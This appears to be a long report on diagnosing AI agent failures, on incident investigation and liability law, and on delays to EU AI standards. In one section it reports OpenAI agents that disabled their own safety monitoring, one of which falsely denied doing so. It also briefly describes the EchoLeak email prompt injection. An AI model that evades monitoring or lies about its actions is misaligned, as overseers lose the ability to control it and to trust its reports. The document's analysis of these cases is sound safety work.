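| Training data | Many conversations in which an annoyed customer gets a refund | Retrain the model without them |
| Model | It overlooked the date on the policy page | Use a different model |
| Instructions | "Resolve complaints generously", with no time limit | State the 30-day limit |
| Retrieved text | The old policy page | Supply the current page |
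| Tool | The refund function pays for orders of any age | Reject orders older than 30 days |
| Deployer (the shop) | It let the agent pay without approval | Require a person to approve refunds above €100 |
| User | The false delivery date | Give the true date |

The shop's engineer restores everything to its state before the payment, then replays the request 100 times unchanged and 100 times with each change that is easy to make. Suppose the agent pays in 60 of the unchanged runs, 5 with the current policy page, 8 with the limit in its instructions, none with the tool check and 57 with the true delivery date. The old page, the vague instructions and the unchecked tool are all causes, since fixing each one lowers the share of runs in which the agent pays, by 0.55, 0.52 and 0.60 respectively, while the lie about the delivery date made little or no difference.

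The definition does not single out one of the three as *the* cause. An engineer would probably choose the tool, because a simple guard there can enforce the limit every time. A manager might want to know who left the old page online, and a court might ask who should pay.

### Why the test is hard to run

The replay in this example took little compute, and its effects were large. Detecting smaller effects takes far more runs. An engineer needs about 350 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a change lowers a failure rate from 40% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs and the change halves that rate, the engineer needs about 47,000 runs of each version.

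Changing one factor at a time can also miss causes. Suppose the agent's memory contains a note from an earlier job that also gives the limit as 60 days. The agent still pays if the engineer updates the page but leaves the note, or removes the note but leaves the old page. Either source is enough to cause the failure, so changing one at a time would wrongly rule out both. To find such causes, the engineer has to change factors in combination, and seven factors have 127 combinations. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) observes that accidents can also arise from interactions even when every component works as designed.

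The shop cannot make some other interventions, such as retraining the model, because it licenses the model from another company. It probably does not know what was in the training data either. The record of the run may also be incomplete. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 logs that contained what each agent wrote but not what it had read. In at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably tell what had caused the failure. An engineer who saw only that the refund agent wrote "within the 60-day limit" would not know whether the agent had read this on a page or made it up.

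### Tracing a failure to training data

The direct way to test whether a training example caused an output is to retrain the model without it. With billions of examples, nobody can do this for each one. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual substitute, which estimates the result of retraining from the finished model. For a model trained on *n* examples, the estimated effect of removing example *z* is

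change in loss on the output ≈ (1/*n*) *g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g_z*

The loss is high when the model gives the output a low probability. The vector *g_z* describes how the example's loss changes as each model parameter changes, and *g* does the same for the output under investigation. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained model's parameters, which affects how far they would move if the example were removed. If the result is positive, removing the example would make the output less likely, so the example supported it.

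For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that removing an example changes the model only slightly, which may not hold if an engineer removes a whole class of conversations.

Influence scores can also point to the wrong property. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests them by training models on text from which researchers can separate out every example that has a chosen property. It warns that an example may score highly because it shares some other feature with the output. For the wrong refund, the top-ranked texts might be about headphones rather than generous refunds.

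Checking the result of a training data attribution method requires retraining the model, which takes a lot of computing time even in research. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, this check took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single graphics processor. Without such a check, a company in a dispute could choose whichever method suits its case. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises this risk and cautions that any one type of method may give an incomplete view.

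Training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example influenced a model's output, can help a developer find mislabelled or malicious examples. It is less useful for correcting a single error, such as a customer-service model granting a refund it should have refused, because the model's tendency to please customers may come from thousands of conversations, each with a tiny influence.

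### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal calculations, can apply the same definition of cause by changing an internal value and observing the output. In the refund example, an engineer could run the model once with the old policy page and once with the current one, then copy one layer's internal values from the second run into the first. If the model no longer issues the refund, the information about the time limit passed through that layer. This experiment is fast and repeatable, but it requires access to the model's internals, which the shop does not have. It also explains only one decision in a run that may contain dozens.

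A model's internal values seem more useful for detecting that a run has failed than for locating the mistake. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 660 runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the simulated help desk. They calculated how far the model's internal state at each step was from its average in successful runs, and scored each run by its most unusual step. A failed run scored higher than a successful one about 79% of the time. Scoring runs by their number of steps instead gave 72%.

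When the same method was used to find the step where a run went wrong, it matched the benchmark's label in 12% to 53% of cases on three sets of failures. Always choosing the last step matched it in 67% to 96%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because most of those labels, by convention, mark the point where the agent gave up. But the researchers also found almost no single internal features that were active in failing steps and inactive in normal ones.

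A monitor like this could help a shop decide which runs to review. But if 5% of runs fail and the monitor flags 10% of the good ones, only about a quarter of its alerts will point to real failures.

### Replaying a run with one change

Replay comes closest to the definition of a cause. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates it for systems in which several agents work together. It splits a log into separate attempts at the task and uses a language model to guess where each attempt went wrong. It then edits the plan or instruction at that point, keeps everything before it and runs the system from there. This turned 18% and 28% of failed runs into successes on two sets of research tasks, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. The replays confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the guesses and left the rest undecided.

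Ma and colleagues also found that any of several edits could repair the same failure. A successful edit therefore shows that changing that step was enough, but changing another step might also have worked. An edit may even fix a run that contained no distinct mistake, for instance by giving the agent a much better plan.

Replay also requires the engineer to restore the whole situation. In the refund example, if the engineer corrected the policy page but left the payment in the database, the agent would see a customer who already had the money, and the replay would test something else. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how easily restoration can go wrong. They saved the state of 24 test runs in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with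 one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The saved states left out the position of the random number generator, so the restored tools failed at different moments than in the original run. An engineer who compared the copies only with each other would have missed the error. When the researchers also saved the generator's position, every copy matched the original. The experiment used a fixed procedure instead of a language model, and the final outcome never changed, so the effect on real agents is unknown. Exact replay may be impossible when a model runs on another company's servers, in which case the engineer has to compare failure rates over many runs.

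### Reading the log

In most work on tracing agent failures, a person or a language model reads the log and names the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced a standard test for this, called Who&When, with 184 failed runs of systems with several agents. Of these, 126 come from automatically generated systems and average about 9 steps, while 58 come from hand-built systems and average about 52. For each run, people labelled the agent responsible and the decisive error, which is the earliest step at which correcting the agent's action would have turned failure into success.

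Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find the decisive error by reading the whole log at once, by going through it step by step, or by repeatedly narrowing the search to one half of the log. The best accuracy was about 54% for identifying the agent responsible and 14% for identifying the step where the error occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a log, so a guess at the wrong step can still name the right agent.

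Results have improved a great deal since then. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log at once, as was done in 2025, and it identified the right step in 28.3% of cases. When they first selected the steps that fed into the final answer and removed repeated text, accuracy rose to 46.2%. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reached 52.7% by having a model map how information passed from step to step and trace the error back through that map.

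Other researchers built harder or larger tests. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with complete records of what each agent read and wrote. LongRCA has 1,140 logs with an average of 156 steps. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures produced on purpose. According to *ReCast* (2026), each came from inserting one error into a successful run and was kept only if the run then failed, so the cause is known. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical program to identify the faulty step by its words and letter sequences, and tested the program on both natural and artificial failures.

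| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best result in 2025 | about 54% | about 14% |
| Who&When | Luo and colleagues | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Complete records | Chen and colleagues, log only | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete records | Chen and colleagues, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |
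| Who&When Pro (inserted errors) | Deng and colleagues, 300 runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro (inserted errors) | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 90.9% |

Scores are much lower on natural errors than on inserted ones. Duan and colleagues' program found 90.9% of the inserted errors but only 27.1% of the natural failures in Chen and colleagues' collection, and 37.5% of those in the automatically generated part of Who&When. It still found 86.8% of the inserted errors after the researchers hid the content words, which suggests that an inserted step differs from its neighbours in style as well as in substance. A real mistake need not differ in style. A diagnosis also has to identify the kind of error, which Deng and colleagues' best setup did correctly for just 41.0% of the inserted errors.

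### How good are the labels?

An accuracy of 53% means that a method agreed with the human labels 53% of the time, and those labels may be wrong. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the Who&When cases and found 14 of the labels uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine of these, the agents had tried several approaches, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, one agent told another to click a button that did not exist, and the second clicked something unrelated. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the clear labels and 7% of the uncertain ones.

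Experts also define the cause of a failure differently. Suppose the refund agent had proposed the payment and a checking agent had approved it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is the proposal, because a correct action there would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the payment was approved. Even with one definition, their annotators' agreement before discussion was 0.72 on which component was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as normal and scores methods against several experts' views.

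Some failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed τ-bench runs, looking for an action after which success was impossible. Only 66 runs (11%) had one. In the others, the agent had usually stopped, or passed the customer to a person, while it could still have finished the job. The share of failed runs with such an action depends heavily on the agent and the task, and was 87% for GPT-4.1 on a set of telephone-support tasks. A wrong refund is easier to trace because the payment is a definite harmful action.

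Logs of many failures can also mislead people about causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the successful attacks in a collection of attacks on agents arrived through responses from online services. This figure mostly reflects how the benchmark was designed, rather than a weakness in how agents handle such responses, because 84.6% of the tasks they had classified delivered the attack that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data could not show whether services were more or less dangerous than local files.

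### Agreeing on the kind of failure

People agree more readily on what kind of failure occurred. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted failures of systems with several agents into 14 kinds in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. They measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa:

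κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ measures how much two people agree, corrected for chance. If they agree on 94% of labels and chance alone would give 50%, κ is 0.88. Cemri and colleagues reached that value after several rounds of refining their definitions of failure types on 15 logs. κ was 0.79 on systems they had not used to refine the definitions, and 0.77 between people and a language model that applied them. The full collection covers 1,642 logs.

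Naming kinds of failure is useful for a standard, because committees need shared names before they can count failures. But naming a failure doesn't identify its cause. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp note, Cemri and colleagues found that poor checking was also frequent in runs that succeeded. When the log of a failed run is labelled "poor checking", the label may therefore describe something the system often does that didn't contribute to that failure.

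Automatic labels also depend on which model assigns them. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same answers and definitions, but their labels still differed on the detailed causes. Agreement is higher when the question is narrower. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that investigates whether failures on a software benchmark come from the agent or from a defective task. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.93), and a model that could run the code and tests came close to them (κ = 0.83). Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task.

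### Asking the model

Asking the agent why it paid the wrong refund is the easiest way to investigate, but its answer may not give the real cause. A language model writes such an explanation as new text, based on the conversation so far, and has no reliable record of the calculations that led to the payment. If the agent replies that it relied on the old policy page, it may be right, but it is in much the same position as an outsider who reads the log. The wording of the question may also influence the answer. An engineer who asks "Why did you ignore the 30-day limit?" has already supplied a cause, and the agent may agree with it.

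Models also seem to be poor judges of their own mistakes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers showed models wrong claims in mathematics and logic, presenting the same wording either as the model's own earlier reasoning or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. Models openly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. A refund agent that reviews its own log may therefore be quicker to notice a fault in the policy page than in its own reasoning, so its explanation is worth testing by replay.

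### A fault that someone can name, fix and retest

A procedure for handling failures needs a fault that someone can name, fix and retest, but it doesn't need a full explanation. In the refund example, it would be enough to record that "the refund function accepts orders older than 30 days". The engineer responsible for that function can add the missing check, and an inspector can confirm that it works without knowing why the model relied on the old page. "The model misunderstood the policy" may be equally true, but it doesn't identify anything specific for the engineer to change.

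The number of clean runs needed to test a repair depends on how often the agent originally failed. If it made the mistake in 60% of replays, five clean runs are good evidence that the repair worked, because an unrepaired agent would pass all five only about 1% of the time. If it made the mistake in 5% of replays, the engineer needs about 60 clean runs, by the rule of three. The engineer should also repeat the ordinary tests, in case the repair has made the agent refuse every refund.

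Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a rule that a committee could adapt. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should show what happens when that part of the history is changed, or use a method whose error rate others have measured against such experiments. They should also report how closely an unchanged replay matches the original run. The rule would suit a company that controls its own tools and documents better than one that rents a complete agent and sees only its replies. It would also require suitable logs.

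Imperfect diagnoses can still lead to useful repairs if someone tests the result. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a program that writes reusable instructions for agents, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual version. Such repairs are hardest when the fault lies in the model itself. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose from memory, there may be no policy page to replace and no tool to restrict. The developer can retrain the model but must then start testing again.

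## How do investigators and courts handle failures whose cause is unclear?

When an AI failure kills or injures someone, people want to know why it happened and who should pay, even if nobody can trace the fault inside the model. Accident investigators usually name several causes and recommend a change for each. Courts have to reach a decision even when the evidence doesn't establish the cause, so they rely on rules about who has to prove what.

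### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, used the system's logs to reconstruct the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

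| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
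| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Two design rules made the misclassification much more dangerous. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the woman was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

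The second rule applied to emergencies. To avoid braking violently at false alarms, the system waited one second without alerting the operator. After that, it braked hard only if this would prevent a crash, not if it would only make the crash less severe. Its braking was limited to 0.71 g, at which a car takes about 27 metres to stop from 43 mph. The car was about 22 metres away when the system recognised the emergency.

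Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted this. She looked up about one second before impact.

### Why NTSB named several causes

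The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience, fatigue and intoxication, the car's mechanical condition and the emergency response. It then considered what might have changed the outcome. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Volvo's own emergency braking might also have prevented it or reduced its severity, but Uber had switched that system off in case its radar interfered with Uber's. Volvo ran simulations, and Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy. A standard car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

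The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to take adequate measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors it cited were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

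The NTSB had specific evidence of a poor safety culture at Uber's testing division. The division had no safety department and no corporate safety plan. It had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely watched the videos of the remaining operator. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing roads away from crosswalks. Investigators cannot replay a crash with a better safety culture, as they can with different brakes, but a poor one helps explain why several safeguards were missing at once.

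As with the wrong refund, more than one change might have prevented the harm, so the NTSB was partly making a judgement when it ranked the operator's distraction above the disabled brakes. The ranking matters less to the NTSB than it would to a court, because the NTSB does not assign blame and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors did have to decide who was criminally liable. In 2019 they decided that Uber was not, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

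None of the NTSB's findings depends on knowing why the classification changed when it did. The learned part of the system worked within written rules and under human supervision, and investigators could examine both. Most of Uber's fixes were also to the rules and the supervision. Uber began keeping an object's tracking history when its classification changed, allowed for jaywalkers, left Volvo's braking system switched on and put a second operator back in the car.

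### An incident OpenAI could not explain

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents doing routine coding work had weakened its safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that the company could not tell whether the agents had been overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring.

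OpenAI's records were good enough to establish what the agents did, which instructions they relied on and that the denial was false. They were as useful for this as the tablet data in Tempe. It is still unclear whether the model was overzealous or tends to evade monitoring, and the right repair depends on the answer. Clearer instructions might correct an overzealous agent, but an agent that tends to evade monitoring might find another way to do so.

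To help separate the two explanations, OpenAI could give agents many similar jobs in which the same vague instruction might justify removing either a monitor or an unrelated component. Removing the monitor more often would suggest evasion, while removing both equally often would make overzealousness the likelier explanation. ABC News reported that OpenAI was developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring, though a model that detects such a test may behave differently. OpenAI was also making monitors harder for its models to disable, which should help under either explanation.

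OpenAI investigated its own product under a voluntary procedure it had published a month earlier in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Uber also supplied much of the evidence about the Tempe crash, but the NTSB drew its own conclusions and could compare them with other organisations' tests.

### What an agent incident report should contain

Outside investigators can do this for AI agents only if they receive the right records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) identify the evidence needed to check each possible cause. They divide causes into system factors, such as training data and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools, and web pages containing malicious text; and cognitive errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. "Cognitive" describes observable faults and does not imply a human-like mind.

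They recommend a fairly short report, with more sensitive material kept in case an investigator asks for it.

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, including written reasoning, with times and anonymised identifiers |
| System information | Exact model and system version, public documentation, and settings such as temperature and random seed | Training methods, test results and a list of changes in each version |
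| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, access requirements and data collected about users | What the agent did with each tool, what it got back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

For severe incidents, they also want developers to give investigators secure access to the same version of the model. With that, the seed and the state of the tools, investigators could replay the run, or at least see how far the replay differed from the original.

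Their example of an inadequate record is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described the attack, and Microsoft fixed the vulnerability. But outsiders could not tell whether the model had mistaken the email for a user's request or had recognised the instructions as malicious and obeyed them anyway. They also could not judge whether the fix addressed the underlying weakness.

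Ezell and colleagues take their approach from aviation and similar industries, but their categories have no clear place for poor supervision or weak safety culture, which were a large part of the NTSB's explanation of the Tempe crash. A report that followed their list exactly might describe an agent's mistake in detail but omit that the company had stopped checking the agent's work.

Complete logs also contain private conversations and are expensive to store. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs for a default period and extend it after an incident or when an agent does riskier work, such as handling someone's money.

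### Standards for logs and incident data

Two draft standards would make logs more uniform. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers what AI systems should be able to log. National bodies voted on an earlier draft, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. The European one, prEN 18229-1, refers to the international standard and adds requirements for the AI Act. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had reached public enquiry.

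The European text, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, ties the amount of logging to the possible harm. For example, if the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify it and its source. The draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event. This would be useful in a case like Tempe, where the important event was that the car did not brake.

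But the draft's definition of traceability is narrower than what an accident investigator needs. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, as the draft interprets it, logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. That check could miss a failure like Uber's in Tempe, where the system followed its design and the design was part of the problem. The draft separately requires logging of events that help people analyse hazardous situations, so the logs should show more than conformity, but how much more depends largely on which hazards the provider identified beforehand.

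ISO/IEC 25870 would standardise the data in an incident report. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents* says the standard is meant to make data collection consistent as laws begin to require reports. In June 2026, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* still listed it as a newly registered project, although a working group had prepared a draft. A presentation by Garris, published by NIST, describes it as covering only harm-related incidents. It may therefore exclude a case where an agent disables a monitor without hurting anyone, depending on how the final text defines harm-related incidents.

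### A reporting duty that depends on the cause

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
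- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

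Suppose an X-ray classifier misses a tumour, a radiologist agrees with it, and the patient dies eleven months later. The provider can't show that an earlier diagnosis would have saved the patient, but it must still report the case if a causal link is reasonably likely. The words "directly or indirectly" cover the radiologist's part in the decision.

The provider makes the first assessment, which is a weakness. An event counts as a serious incident only if the system led to it, so a provider that doubts the link could argue that the 15 days have not begun. That argument is easier to make when the failure is hard to trace. Article 73 does protect the evidence once an investigation starts. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

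Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Under a 2025 draft of the code of practice for these developers, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, reports would include the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and an analysis of root causes. At that point, the EU had not said how to do this analysis or what evidence to use.

### When courts may presume the cause

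The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data without proving that the company was negligent. They still have to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between the two. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so the online shop whose agent paid a wrong refund could not claim under it.

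The directive makes proof easier in several ways:

- If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The directive's recitals include products that lack a legally required means of recording their operation.
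- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant must first show that what the court is to presume is likely.

The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

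Suppose that an app for detecting melanoma normally misses 10% of cases, and a faulty update raises this to 40%. The updated app misses one user's melanoma, and the delay harms her. If the company kept her photograph and the old version of the app, it can run one on the other and find out whether the update caused the miss. If it deleted either, only the miss rates are left. Let *p₀* be the normal miss rate and *p₁* the rate after the update. If the update never corrected a miss, then

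probability that the update caused this miss = (*p₁* − *p₀*)/*p₁*

The result is 75%, because the old version would have missed about 10 of every 40 cases that the updated one misses. If the update had raised the miss rate only to 15%, the result would be 33%. A court that takes "likely" to mean "more likely than not" would presume causation in the first case but not in the second. The directive does not give a numerical threshold for "likely", so courts in different countries may disagree.

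The court must also decide whether the app was defective, since every such app misses some melanomas. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If no standard sets a maximum miss rate, a judge may have to choose one after the injury, guided only by the two sides' experts.

### Is the shift fair?

The main argument for the presumptions is that the company has the model, the logs and the staff who understand them, while the injured person may have only a few screenshots. Even with complete logs, current methods often fail to find the step where an agent went wrong. If courts required full proof, many valid claims would fail because the injured person could not prove the cause. The presumptions shift more of the risk of missing evidence to the company, which could have recorded it.

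The directive also lets a person sue both the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component, such as a licensed model. If both are liable, each can owe the full amount, and they can settle their shares between themselves.

The main argument against the presumptions is that companies may pay for harm they did not cause. If courts presumed causation whenever the melanoma app's miss rate rose from 10% to 15%, two-thirds of the payments would be for cancers that the old version would also have missed. Rebutting a presumption may be as hard as proving the original claim, because the company may not know why its model made the mistake either. Insurance costs could then keep a medical product off the market even though it prevents more harm than it causes.

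A company can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. If courts accepted it whenever a model's behaviour was unexplained, claimants would lose much of the help they receive. The defence should be harder to use when an ordinary test would have found the high miss rate, even if nobody could explain the rate.

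Disclosure rules have a mixed effect on record-keeping. Courts can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has, so a company with no legal duty to keep logs may see an advantage in deleting them early. For a high-risk system, however, having no means of logging can count against the provider. The AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months, but claimants normally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

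The shift is easiest to defend when a company has lost or withheld the evidence. When the company has preserved and disclosed everything and the cause is still unknown, the presumption works more like compulsory insurance. That may be a reasonable way to compensate people, but engineers learn nothing from the judgment about what to repair.

### Can incident data improve standards yet?

Aviation has formal systems for collecting detailed reports on accidents and near misses, and a shared classification of causes that ranges from pilot error to the organisation's practices. Public AI incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues describe a database that listed "distributional bias" as the technical cause when a chatbot insulted minorities. Without internal records, nobody could tell whether the bias came from, for example, the instructions given to the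 people who rated the chatbot's answers.

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk, and the analysis of AI incidents "remains nascent". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices in setting up a reporting system, including whether an incident must already have caused harm to be reported, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens after a report.

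The choice of whether to count events that caused no harm may matter most for standards. Before Tempe, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and in none did the test car hit a pedestrian. A committee that counted only crashes would probably have worried about rear-end collisions. Operators' encounters with people crossing away from crosswalks were a better warning, but nobody had been hurt in them.

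Incident counts also cannot give a failure rate without the number of uses. Ten reports of dangerous medical advice could come from 10,000 conversations or from 100 million. Developers have these totals, but journalists and most databases do not.

A committee can still improve a standard by adding a hazard or a test drawn from a single well-documented incident. Thatcham's track test, with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road, could become a test for other cars. A committee could require developers to check whether an agent can switch off its own monitor, without waiting for OpenAI to explain why two of its agents weakened theirs. Neither incident shows how many failures a standard should tolerate.

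## Are these gaps the reason AI standards are late?

The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in 2023, but by late October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published only one. Missing measurement methods or slow institutions could explain the delay. If missing methods are the main cause, standards that require product testing should be later than those that only cover how a company organises its work. Both kinds should be late if the main cause is slow institutions.

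### The European timetable

CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The main events so far are listed below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text of the AI Act |
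| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt fast-track measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the duties for high-risk systems |
| January 2026 | The quality-management draft fails its first vote |
| Mid-2026 | The EU adopts the postponement; the risk-management draft is in public enquiry |
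| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the quality-management standard, EN 18286 |
| August 2026 | JTC 21, their AI committee, starts separate projects for accuracy and robustness |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

The deadlines were never realistic. The first deadline allowed 23 months. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) puts the average time for a European standard at six years, which the Commission hopes to cut to four. At the average pace, standards requested in May 2023 would be ready in May 2029. The Commission also made its request before legislators had finished the law, so the committee had nine months between the final text and the first deadline. The second deadline came two months after the updated request.

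In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, which *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then show them to the working groups for final comments. A draft that won enough support in the public enquiry could be published without the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

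A month later the Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk systems start only once standards and other support were available, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament and the Council adopted in 2026, sets fixed dates instead. The duties for uses such as hiring and law enforcement moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators gave the missing standards as one reason. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the delay only gives the EU more time, and that the real problem is how much the Act requires of high-risk systems.

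The timetable covers only high-risk systems. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so the record does not show how long a committee would need to write one.

### A quality-management standard in about two years

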